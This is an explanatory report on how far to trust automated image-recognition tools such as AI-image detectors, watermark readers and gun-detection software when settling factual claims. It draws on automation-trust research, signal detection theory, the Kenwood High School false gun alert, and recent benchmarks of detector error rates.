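# Deciding how far to trust automated image recognition for factual claims

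## What it means to trust an image tool the right amount

Automated image recognition software takes in a picture and produces a statement about it, such as which objects or whose face it shows, or how likely it is that a computer made it. Police forces, newsrooms, social media platforms and courts use these statements to settle questions of fact. The software makes mistakes, and people sometimes believe it too readily and sometimes ignore it when it is right. Researchers who study automation worked on this problem for decades before image tools became common, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from their work.

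A reader sends a news editor a photograph of a flooded hospital ward, and a detector labels it "AI-generated". The sender isn't answering the phone and the page closes in an hour. The editor could drop a genuine photograph of something that matters to readers, or overrule the detector and publish a fake. The editor has to decide how much weight to give the detector's verdict. In this report, a verdict is whatever an image tool reports, such as a label, a match, a score or a sentence.

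### How a score becomes a verdict

Image tools differ in what they report. An object classifier names the things in a picture, such as a dog or a rifle. Face search compares one face with a large database and lists possible matches, ranked by similarity. An AI-image detector estimates whether a picture is AI-generated or AI-edited, usually from patterns in the pixels, though detectors called watermark readers look for a hidden signal that some image generators add to their images. Chatbots that accept images can describe a picture in sentences and, if asked, give an opinion on whether it is real.

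Most of these verdicts depend on a score, which the program compares with a cut-off called the threshold. Suppose the flood photograph scores 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program will label it "AI-generated" if the threshold is 0.5, but not if the threshold is 0.7.

Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the choice reflects a view about which mistakes matter. A false positive here is a genuine photograph labelled as AI, and a false negative is a fake that the tool misses. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026), a study of programs that separate AI pictures from human art, tried 99 evenly spaced thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 on a set of validation images. It kept the one with the best balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI pictures caught and the share of human pictures cleared, and used it unchanged in every later test. The paper notes that the usual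 threshold of 0.5 works badly when the scores don't centre on 0.5, and that its own method assumes the two errors are equally bad. An editor may well disagree with that assumption, but the screen doesn't show that it was made.

A threshold that works for one collection of pictures can also be wrong for another. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that existing detectors often pass fakes as real when the fakes differ from those in their training data. Adding a single learned correction to the scores, tuned on a small sample of the new pictures, significantly improved the detectors without changing anything else in them. The scores evidently contained useful information that was lost in the original verdicts.

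### Trust and reliance

The standard account of how far to trust a machine is Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which reviews research on pilots, plant operators and others who work with automatic systems. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the machine reports. To connect the two, Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. An editor may distrust a detector but still hold back a photograph it flags because company policy requires it, or trust the detector but skip it because there is no time.

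In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 390 people to sort real faces from synthetic ones with the help of a detector's labels. How much people trusted the detector was not a statistically significant predictor of how often they followed it. Most participants distrusted the detectors, so the result may not carry over to a newsroom where most people trust the tool. It is still a reason not to treat a survey of staff attitudes as a measure of what staff do.

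In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on a machine too much and following it when it is wrong, from disuse, which is neglecting a machine that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to notice a fault in the automated navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often happen because designers ignore the base rate, meaning how common the target is among the cases checked. If few of the pictures that reach a local paper are AI fakes, a detector tuned as though half of them were will flag many genuine photographs, and the staff will stop using it.

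### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration, one of three terms Lee and See use to describe how well trust fits a machine, is the match between how much a person trusts the machine and what it can do. An editor who treats a detector as near-infallible, when it errs on a third of compressed screenshots, trusts it too much. An editor who stops using a detector for good because it once flagged a staff photographer's genuine picture trusts it too little, and may be giving up a tool that is usually right.

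Resolution is how finely trust varies as the machine's capability varies. With poor resolution, a large difference in capability produces a small difference in trust. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives a neat case. Participants worked with two supposed detectors, one described as labelling 3% of real images synthetic and the other 30%. On a seven-point scale, average trust came to 3.75 for the better one and 3.62 for the worse. A tenfold difference in the announced error rate had moved the needle by about an eighth of a point. (No detector existed. The researchers scripted the labels, and made half of them wrong under both descriptions, so participants had only the announced rate to tell the two apart.)

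Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. If a chatbot reads the street signs in a photograph correctly and an editor therefore accepts its opinion that the photograph is genuine, the editor's trust has what Lee and See call low functional specificity, because it extends from one function to another. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, which concerns changes over time and circumstance. A detector that worked on last year's image generators may fail on one released this month, so an editor with high temporal specificity trusts the detector less from the day of the release until it has been tested again.

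Engineers call a tool's scores calibrated when they match how often the tool is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% are correct. Calibrated trust is a property of the person using the tool, and either can exist without the other. Suppose a detector labels pictures as fake with 95% confidence, but only two in three of them are. Its score is badly calibrated, but an editor who has kept a tally and reads "95%" as "two in three" has well-calibrated trust in it.

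### Acting on an alarm and relaxing in its absence

So far "following the tool" has covered two different acts, which Meyer separated in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance is taking no precautions as long as the alarm is silent, a narrower meaning than Lee and See give the word. The editor complies by holding the flood photograph because of the label, and relies, in Meyer's sense, by publishing the next photograph without a further check because the detector flagged nothing.

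Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that whether to act on an alarm should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, which false positives lower. Whether to relax when there is no alarm should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of clean results that are correct, which false negatives lower. So a desk could sensibly act on every flag from a detector while ignoring its clean results, or the reverse.

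People don't fully separate their trust in an alert's alarms from their trust in its silence. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, with an audible alert for failures. One group's alert gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials and never missed a failure. Another group's missed 32 failures and never gave a false alarm. All the students were told which kind of error to expect. Misses made them trust silence less but didn't change how they responded to alarms, as Meyer's logic predicts. False alarms weakened both their response to alarms and their trust in silence. Students in the false-alarm group kept checking the gauge, and tracked the target worse, even though the alert's silence was completely reliable.

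Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with images. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3 after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". When red cues were right only 75% of the time, students gave no weight to the green cues, although those were right 90% of the time. When red cues were right 95% of the time, the green ones began to influence students. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how students responded to red ones. With about 15 students in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the harm from false alarms appears in both experiments. On this evidence, staff will lose confidence in a detector's clean results if it wrongly flags genuine photographs, even when those results are accurate.

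Zhou and colleagues' experiment points the other way. Participants who had not first read about the harms of deepfakes accepted a "real" label 74% of the time from the detector with 30% false positives, and 67% of the time from the one with 3%. They may have reasoned that a detector that flags so readily would rarely miss a fake. The results could differ because the students in the earlier experiments experienced the errors and got feedback after each trial, whereas these participants read an error rate in the instructions. None of these tasks closely resembles an editor checking an image an hour before deadline, and in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticize research on reliance more generally for largely neglecting realistic decisions.

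An organisation can measure how often its staff follow an image tool's results. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* gives two measures for baggage scanners. Compliance is the share of flagged bags that the screener also rejects, and reliance, in Meyer's sense, is the share of unflagged bags that the screener also passes. A picture desk could calculate both from a log of the tool's results and its editors' decisions.

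Neither share shows whether the person was right to agree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to prefer a machine's recommendation to one's own judgement or to contrary evidence, even when that evidence is better. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) distinguish two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation without checking it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An editor who has the photographer's full, unedited sequence of frames but drops the picture because of the label makes an error of commission.

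### Telling fakes apart, and leaning towards one answer

Participants who believed "real" labels from the detector that flagged pictures more readily were making a sound inference only if the two detectors were equally good at telling fakes from genuine pictures and differed only in where the threshold sat. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions between two kinds of thing, gives a way to state this condition. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the theory with two overlapping humps, one showing the spread of scores for genuine pictures and the other, further to the right, showing the spread for AI pictures. The threshold is a vertical line through both. The part of the AI hump to the right of the line is the hit rate, the share of AI pictures flagged, and the part of the genuine hump to the right of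 the line is the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine pictures flagged.

Sliding the line left raises both rates, and sliding it right lowers both. Getting more hits with fewer false alarms requires moving the humps apart. Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. It is calculated as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. At d′ = 0, the tool cannot distinguish the two kinds at all.

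The table applies this to imaginary detectors. The figures for Tool A at its low threshold come from an example by Stanislaw and Todorov, and those for Tool B come from WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial. The other rows follow from the formula.

| Tool and threshold | AI pictures flagged (hits) | Genuine pictures flagged (false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, low threshold | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2.00 |
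| Tool A, middle threshold | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.00 |
| Tool A, high threshold | 69.1% | 6.7% | 2.00 |
| Tool B | 90% | 30% | 1.81 |
| Tool C, no better than chance | 30% | 30% | 0 |

A seller could advertise Tool A as catching 93% of fakes, or as wrongly flagging fewer than 7% of genuine pictures. Each claim is true, but no single setting achieves both. Plain accuracy also misleads. On a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine pictures, Tool A gets 84% right at the middle threshold and 81% at the other two, though its ability to tell fakes from genuine pictures is the same at all three. But the measure of that ability stays constant as the threshold moves only if both humps are bell-shaped and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal widths especially doubtful.

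The same measure works for people. In the gauge experiment, students with no aid spotted failures with a d′ of 3.03, while students with the aid prone to false alarms managed 2.04, so that aid made them worse at the task than having no aid. The measure also helped explain why radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, a problem that the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported in 1949 and that his profession found disturbing. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that part of the explanation was that some radiologists were readier than others to answer yes. To address this, radiologists learned to go through all the images with a low bar for suspicion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high bar. A picture desk could adopt the same routine.

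### The order of the decision

The editor with the flood photograph first has to find out what the tool's result means. "AI-generated" might mean that a program invented the whole ward, or that somebody used an editing tool to remove a lamp post from the view through the window. The editor needs to know which before asking how often the detector is wrong about it on pictures like this one, with false positives and false negatives counted separately. A single accuracy figure from the maker's website isn't enough.

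Those error rates, combined with the base rate, give the probability that this photograph is a fake. That probability can be low even if the detector has few false positives, because most of the photographs it flags will be real if fakes are rare enough. The editor then weighs this probability against evidence that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a call to the hospital, other people's pictures of the same ward, or a provenance record (signed data, attached to some files, showing how the picture was captured and edited).

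The last step is to write a rule for the desk, so that the next editor doesn't have to work this out an hour before deadline. It would set out which results require a phone call, who may overrule the tool and on what grounds, and whether a clean result permits anything.

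## Checking that the tool answered the question being asked

The editor with the flood photograph can start by writing down three things. The first is the factual claim that the picture shows a ward in the local hospital under water this morning. The second is the much narrower question the detector answered, which is whether the pixels in this file resemble those of the AI-made pictures its developers trained it on. The third is a list of whatever has to be true for an answer to the narrow question to settle the claim.

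The label "AI-generated" shows that the sender's story is false only if the picture's resemblance to generated images means that a generator made it, and the generator invented the water. An editor who published the picture because the detector flagged nothing would be assuming that it came from a camera and was taken in this hospital this morning. Writing these assumptions down lets someone check them.

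The table does the same for five common tools.

| Tool | What a positive result reports | Claim somebody wants to settle | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark reader | The file carries this maker's mark | The scene is invented | The maker's software created the scene and didn't just retouch a photograph of it |
| Pixel-based detector | The picture resembles the generated images used in training | The event didn't happen | A generator caused the resemblance, and it made up the part that matters |
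| Face search | This is the most similar face held | This is the person in the picture | The database includes the person, and no lookalike ranks higher |
| Object detector | This looks like a gun | Somebody here is armed and dangerous | The object is a gun, it is real, and the person holding it means harm |
| Species app | This is the closest species the app knows | This is safe to eat | The app knows the species, the photograph shows what separates it from poisonous lookalikes, and the advice on eating it is right |

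Face search and species apps share a weakness because they nearly always return a nearest match. A face search can rank someone first even when the right person isn't in the database, and police have arrested people after treating such a match as an identification.

A species app that identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible can cause a death, while the opposite mistake only means a missed meal. Suppose a forager photographs a small white mushroom from above and the app identifies it as an edible puffball. The app has compared one view of the mushroom with pictures of species it was trained on, but a young destroying angel, which is deadly, can look much like a puffball from outside. Foragers tell them apart by slicing the mushroom from top to bottom. A puffball is solid white inside, while a young destroying angel shows the outline of a cap and stem. If the photograph doesn't show the cut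 surface, even a very good app lacks the information to tell them apart. The identification also applies only to the mushroom in the picture, and not to any others the forager may have in the basket.

### Alarms and clean results both mislead

When a watermark reader finds nothing, that means only that it couldn't detect one company's watermark in that file. The picture may come from a generator that adds no watermark or adds another company's, or editing may have destroyed the watermark. A pixel-based detector may pass a picture because a camera took it, or because the detector wasn't trained on images from the generator that made it. Even a real photograph can have a false caption, such as one that gives the wrong place or date.

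Watermark readers sometimes report a mark that isn't there, but an alarm can also mislead when the tool makes no technical mistake. If a photographer uses AI software to brighten a dark corner in a photo of a flooded ward, a detector may correctly flag the file as AI-edited, even though the flood was real. Even a wholly generated picture can show something that happened, as an illustrator's drawing can.

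### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

A gun-detection alert at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, led to an armed search even though reviewers had already cancelled it. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice and had been eating a bag of Doritos. The county's schools use software from Omnilert that searches images from thousands of security cameras for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the software's alert went out for review at 7:04 p.m.

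Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image first. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that they verified and forwarded it because it "closely resembled a gun being held". "Verified" here can only mean that a person agreed with the software that the object looked like a gun. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the school system's head of school safety, a safety manager and a county police liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to a lawsuit Allen and three other students filed in 2026, the three reviewers recognised a bag of crisps.

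That should have ended the matter. Under the school system's procedure, the safety department decides whether to call the police, and other staff receive alerts only for their information. But according to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that 15 people had received this alert, five in the school system and ten in the police. One was the principal, who opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation, which arrived as another text.

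At 7:17 the principal contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found the bag.

Accounts differ on whether the principal missed the cancellation or disregarded it. She told the inspector general that she noticed it only after speaking to the police, and school officials have said the same. The lawsuit alleges that she overrode it, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, but no court has ruled on this. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but the school system's timeline, the complaint and Omnilert's statement all put it within about two minutes of the alert.

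The software had reported that something looked like a gun, but by the time police reached the school, the report had become that a person had a weapon. The three officials who had considered whether there was a gun had decided 17 minutes earlier that there wasn't. According to the lawsuit, the responding officers also had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

The alert was also a narrower result than it sounded, because it meant only that somebody should check an image for a possible firearm. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand had set it off, while Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Either way, the software was responding to how the scene looked. According to the complaint, the alert had a confidence rating of 90%, but that can hardly have been the chance that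 a student was armed, since fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required staff to notify the police. In its statement about the lawsuit, Omnilert said the system sends on anything that could be a firearm because missing a real one is the worst outcome.

Even the 1% figure has changed meaning as people have repeated it. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit cites the inspector general for a finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. But an alert that didn't need the police isn't necessarily a false positive, since the object might have been a toy gun that the software correctly flagged. The head of school security in Charles County, another Maryland district that uses the same product, told the *Banner* that there had been no false positives, but he also described contacting parents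 when a flagged student turned out to be playing with a toy weapon. He may count a toy gun as a correct detection, which is reasonable if the question is whether the object looks like a gun. A principal who wants to know whether a student is armed would count it as a false alarm.

Charles County sends its alerts only to the security team. That would have prevented the error at Kenwood, which was made by someone who received the alert but wasn't responsible for judging it. It wouldn't help when the software misses a gun. Landymore's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor of a Tennessee school shooting is suing Omnilert because its system failed to detect the handgun. Cameras also can't see a gun in a bag, so the absence of an alert doesn't establish that nobody is armed.

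### From "is it AI?" to "did it happen?"

Most research on suspicious pictures has focused on whether a computer made them. The system in *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a picture with no caption, labels the situation it shows "supported" or "refuted" based on outside evidence, and explains why. How the picture was made does not determine the label.

To test this, they assembled 10,174 pictures, 3,114 supported and 7,060 refuted. They made most of them with image generators. Some of these depict documented events accurately, others change one detail of a documented event, and others show real people or institutions in events that never happened. The rest came from the web, including false images that fact-checkers had investigated. Two experts reviewed each picture and its label, and a third settled disagreements. The refuted pictures cover twelve kinds of error,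 including a wrong date, a wrong place, an altered number, a meeting that never took place and a faked social media post.

Knowing whether a picture is AI-made is a poor guide to whether the scene it shows is true. Of the 1,527 pictures held back for testing, 1,238 were AI-generated, and 233 of those show something true while 1,005 show something false. A perfect AI-image detector would label all 1,238 "AI-made". Suppose, for simplicity, that the other 289 were all photographs (some weren't). Someone who read "AI-made" as false and "not AI-made" as true would then reject the 233 true AI-generated pictures and accept 145 false photographs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on true pictures and on false ones, would be about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

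The system, also called EviScene, is a language model that can read images and use tools. At each turn it writes brief reasoning and takes one action, such as enlarging part of the picture, reading its text, searching the web, running a reverse image search, or comparing the picture with one it has found. The result goes into a running record that guides the next action. After at most 24 actions it gives a verdict and cites the evidence. The researchers blocked fact-checking websites so it couldn't look up the answer there.

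Wang and colleagues tested several commercial and open models twice, once with the picture alone and once with the tools. They also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 4,872 reviewed investigations carried out by a larger model. They then found points where the small model had gone wrong, gave it a hint about procedure and let it continue. If it reached a correct and well-supported verdict, they trained it to make the same choice without the hint.

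The table gives balanced accuracy and the share of all test pictures for which the system reached the right verdict and gave sufficient grounds for it.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, picture alone | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Right with sufficient grounds, picture alone | Right with sufficient grounds, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
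| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 65.7% | 72.3% | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | not reported | 79.1% | not reported | 52.3% |

The tools improved the reasons much more than the verdicts. With them, GPT-5.5 went from correct verdicts on 1,130 pictures to 1,149, while the number with sufficient grounds rose from 56 to 771. Some of that rise is unsurprising, since a model that can't search has little evidence to offer. But it matters to anyone using the verdict, because an editor can open the exhibition schedule or official record that the system cites, but can't follow up a bare "refuted". The trained model gave 1,199 correct verdicts, 798 of them with sufficient grounds, so about a third lacked adequate support. Without web search, its share with sufficient grounds fell by 16 points and its balanced accuracy by fewer than 5.

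Some models strongly favoured one answer. Working from the picture alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 97% of the false pictures but accepted only 29% of the true ones, while GLM-4.6V accepted 95% of the true pictures but caught only 24% of the false ones. A verdict of "refuted" from Gemini 3.1 Pro or "supported" from GLM-4.6V is therefore weak evidence.

The scores for grounds deserve more caution than those for verdicts. Gemini 3.7 Flash did the grading, but it was also one of the models under test and had helped select the material for the small model's last round of training. That round raised the small model's score for grounds by less than two points, a gain that the grader's preferences could plausibly explain. The jump from 2% to 43% when the untrained model got the tools is too large to explain that way.

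The test also differs from the editor's problem. The experts discarded pictures whose facts they couldn't settle, and the system has to answer "supported" or "refuted" with no option to say it can't tell. The web may have nothing yet about a flood that began an hour ago. The system doesn't receive the sender's message either, so it could label a real photograph of an earlier flood at the same hospital "supported".

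## Finding out how often the tool, and the person, is wrong

Once the editor knows what a detector's label refers to, the next step is to find out how often the label is wrong on pictures like the one of the flooded ward. Published figures for the same tool can differ widely. The developers of Community Forensics, an open-source detector, claimed 89.2% accuracy, but researchers who later tested it independently got 75%. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) got 53.7%, hardly better than chance.

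In April 2026, Ali, of the Alan Turing Institute, collected 2,000 pictures from X attributed to GPT-Image-2, a generator OpenAI had released that week. He added 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The detector flagged 150 of the AI pictures and one of the photographs. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The detector caught 150 fakes and passed 1,999 photographs, so its accuracy was 2,149 out of 4,000, or about 54%.

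The developers trained the detector before GPT-Image-2 existed, but that explains only part of its poor performance. The AI pictures tended to score higher than the photographs, but nearly all the AI pictures still fell below the default threshold. The detector's d′ is about 1.85, a rough figure because it rests on a single false positive. Another open detector in the same test caught 85.0% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 16.8% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of 2.00. The two detectors were almost equally good at telling fakes from photographs, but their accuracy differed by 30 percentage points because of their thresholds.

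### Reading a test report

Some tests contain no genuine pictures. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) covers four detectors and 14,000 images, all generated, and defines accuracy as the share that a detector correctly called fake. A program that labelled every picture "fake" would score 100%. The figures are useful to someone worried about missing fakes, but an editor with a flagged photograph needs the false positive rate, which can't be measured without genuine pictures.

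Other tests report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the detector gives a random AI picture a higher score than a random genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUC is a fair way to compare detectors because it doesn't depend on any one threshold, but an editor uses a detector at one threshold. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, found that a detector called DMID had an AUC of about 0.92 on one generator's pictures but caught only 35% of them at the default threshold of 0.5. If the scores form two equally wide bell curves, an AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a d′ of about 2, the same as the imaginary Tool A, and a tool set to catch 35% of AI pictures would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of genuine ones. A desk that wants to be able to trust the tool's flags might choose that setting, but it would be a poor choice for a desk that publishes whatever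 the tool passes, because 65% of the AI pictures would get through.

The choice of pictures matters as much as the choice of measure. If the genuine pictures in a test are small and blurred and the fakes are large and sharp, a detector can do well by measuring sharpness. To prevent this, Gushchin and colleagues used software to describe real photographs, turned the descriptions into prompts for 42 generators, and applied the same quality limits to the real and generated pictures. They then selected a hard subset in which the two were most alike in subject and quality. A detector called RINE has an AUC of 0.97 on GenImage, an older benchmark. On the hard subset, after the researchers had compressed, blurred or otherwise altered the pictures, it scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. They designed the subset as a stress test, so RINE's score on everyday pictures would probably fall between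 the two.

A reader of a test report should also ask whether the tool's makers trained it on the generator being tested. Ali ran 400 of his images through Hive, a commercial detector, which caught 84% of the AI pictures. Hive also predicts which generator made a picture, and its prediction was GPT-Image-2 for 117 of the 168 it caught, so its developers had evidently trained it on that generator's output. The 84% therefore doesn't show how well Hive detects pictures from generators it wasn't trained on.

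### Newer generators

Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024, was for a time the usual evidence that detectors perform worse on fakes found online than in laboratory tests. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) describe the drops in performance it exposed as severe. The collection's fakes are now two years old, and later tests cover generators that didn't exist when it was compiled.

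*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports detection accuracy separately for 33 generators. The detector B-Free scored 98.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early generator, but 72.1% on GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5. Another detector, FOX, scored 99.7%, 76.3% and 72.9% on the same three. It was trained on pictures from none of them, so its Stable Diffusion score shows that a detector can do well on an unfamiliar generator. Gushchin and colleagues also found that some generators missing from the training data were easier to detect than some that were in it. An editor therefore can't tell from a list of "supported" generators how well a tool will do on the one that matters.

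*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested pictures that had misled people. It used 10,866 AI pictures from posts on X between 2023 and 2025 that users had corrected through the site's Community Notes scheme, and compared them with the same number of real photographs that had circulated with misleading captions. The real photographs had also aroused suspicion, so the set is close to what reaches a picture desk.

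The detector RINE caught 75% of the AI pictures from early 2023 but 39% of those from late 2025, and B-Free fell from 71% to 42%. The rate at which detectors wrongly flagged real photographs barely changed. For RINE it was about 31% in late 2025. By then RINE flagged AI pictures only slightly more often than real ones, so a flag was little evidence that a picture was AI-generated.

The labels in this test aren't perfect. The researchers assigned them by searching the notes for keywords and by asking Gemma 3, a Google model that reads images, to classify each post with its note. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels and 92% of the "miscaptioned" ones, so even a flawless detector would have seemed wrong on nearly a tenth of the pictures. Gemma 3 was also one of the models tested, which may have raised its score. Neither problem easily explains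 why detection fell so far in three years.

### Copies, screenshots and edits

Pictures seldom reach an editor as the camera or generator produced them. Apps compress and shrink them, and people take screenshots or photograph a screen. Many detectors depend on faint patterns in the pixels, which this handling can destroy.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, measured how much harder it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones after they have been shared or re-digitised. They used 10,000 pictures of each kind and sent each picture through messaging apps and social networks two to six times. Separately, they re-digitised each one by scanning or photographing a printout, or by photographing it on a screen or projected on a wall. They tested 17 detectors and 10 chatbots on the original, shared and re-digitised versions. The table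 gives five of the results, rounded to whole numbers.

| Tool | AI caught, original | AI caught, shared | AI caught, re-digitised | Genuine flagged, original | Genuine flagged, shared | Genuine flagged, re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 94% | 93% | 64% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| AIDE | 79% | 75% | 76% | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| DIRE | 90% | 90% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| SAFE | 98% | 1% | 2% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
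| GPT-4o (chatbot) | 96% | 79% | 69% | 7% | 10% | 23% |

SAFE caught more of the original fakes than any other tool, but after a few rounds of sharing it labeled nearly everything genuine. DIRE still worked after sharing but failed when somebody had photographed or scanned the picture. A "clean" result from either tool is worthless on the kind of copy it handles badly, and the user can't tell this from the result. AIDE was mediocre on the originals but lost almost no accuracy on the altered copies. The researchers had also adjusted most of these detectors using part of their own dataset, so a detector straight from its maker would probably do worse.

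Changes made to a picture as it is shared can cause a tool to miss more fakes or to flag more genuine pictures. Gushchin and colleagues altered their pictures with chains of one to five changes, drawn from 35 kinds and five strengths. Repeated compression mostly made specialised detectors miss more fakes, while newer compression methods that use neural networks mostly made them flag more genuine pictures. A model of the kind that powers chatbots became more likely to answer "AI" whatever the alteration, so it caught more fakes but wrongly flagged more genuine pictures. GPT-4o, in the table above, also flagged more genuine pictures after re-digitisation, though it caught fewer fakes. A chatbot may therefore wrongly flag a much-forwarded photograph of a real flood. Because Gushchin and colleagues applied the changes in chains, their results can't isolate the effect of one step, such as a crop.

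Watermark checkers can also miss AI images. SynthID is an invisible watermark that Google developed and OpenAI has adopted. Testers at the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) found that Google's checker failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image, and they warn that heavy compression or editing can defeat it. Ali ran 200 GPT-Image-2 pictures through OpenAI's checker, which found the watermark in 36. All 36 were posted on or after 25 April 2026, when OpenAI seems to have begun adding the watermark, but they made up only 65% of the 55 pictures posted from that day on. The checker reported no watermark in any of the 200 genuine photographs.

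Detectors also often miss partial edits. In *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), The New York Times tested detectors on an altered photograph of an arrested woman that the White House had posted, and most judged it to be real. Most also missed edits the newspaper had made for the test. Nearly all of a partly edited picture can come from a camera, and the small part that doesn't may be what matters to the story.

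### How current tools compare

The newspaper put images, video and audio through more than a dozen detectors and chatbots, in over 1,000 scans. Many of the tools spotted a simple generated picture of two people laughing, though ChatGPT failed to recognise it moments after making it. The tools struggled with a picture of an invented seaside port that had few visible flaws. Overall they did better on genuine pictures than on fakes, and the newspaper concluded that users should back up any verdict with other research. The chief executive of one company, AI or Not, told Thompson, the reporter, that its newest model correctly identified the images its public version had missed. That may be true, but the company reran only pictures it already knew to be fake, so the test gives no false positive rate.

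Three research teams have published both error rates for recent tools. For *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-Image-2 to make 600 false documents, such as official notices, receipts, exam papers and screenshots of news pages. They compared these with 450 real ones from the web, some of them edited to balance the mix of styles. The table shows their results alongside those of Ali and of Chrysidis and colleagues, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

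| Test | Tool | AI pictures caught | Genuine pictures flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali: pictures from X, old Flickr photographs | Hive | 84.0% | 0% | cannot be computed |
| Ali: same | Open-source ensemble | 79.1% | 5.5% | 2.41 |
| Yang and colleagues: documents and screenshots | Hive | 75.2% | 0.9% | 3.05 |
| Yang and colleagues: same | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 2.26 |
| Yang and colleagues: same | Sightengine | 54.6% | 5.6% | 1.70 |
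| Yang and colleagues: same | AI or Not | 53.7% | 6.7% | 1.59 |
| Yang and colleagues: same | GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 0.78 |
| Yang and colleagues: same | Llama 3.2 11B | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0.27 |
| Chrysidis and colleagues: misleading posts on X | GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 1.16 |
| Chrysidis and colleagues: same | Gemma 3 27B | 70.2% | 31.0% | 1.03 |
| Chrysidis and colleagues: same | B-Free | 52.7% | 27.8% | 0.66 |

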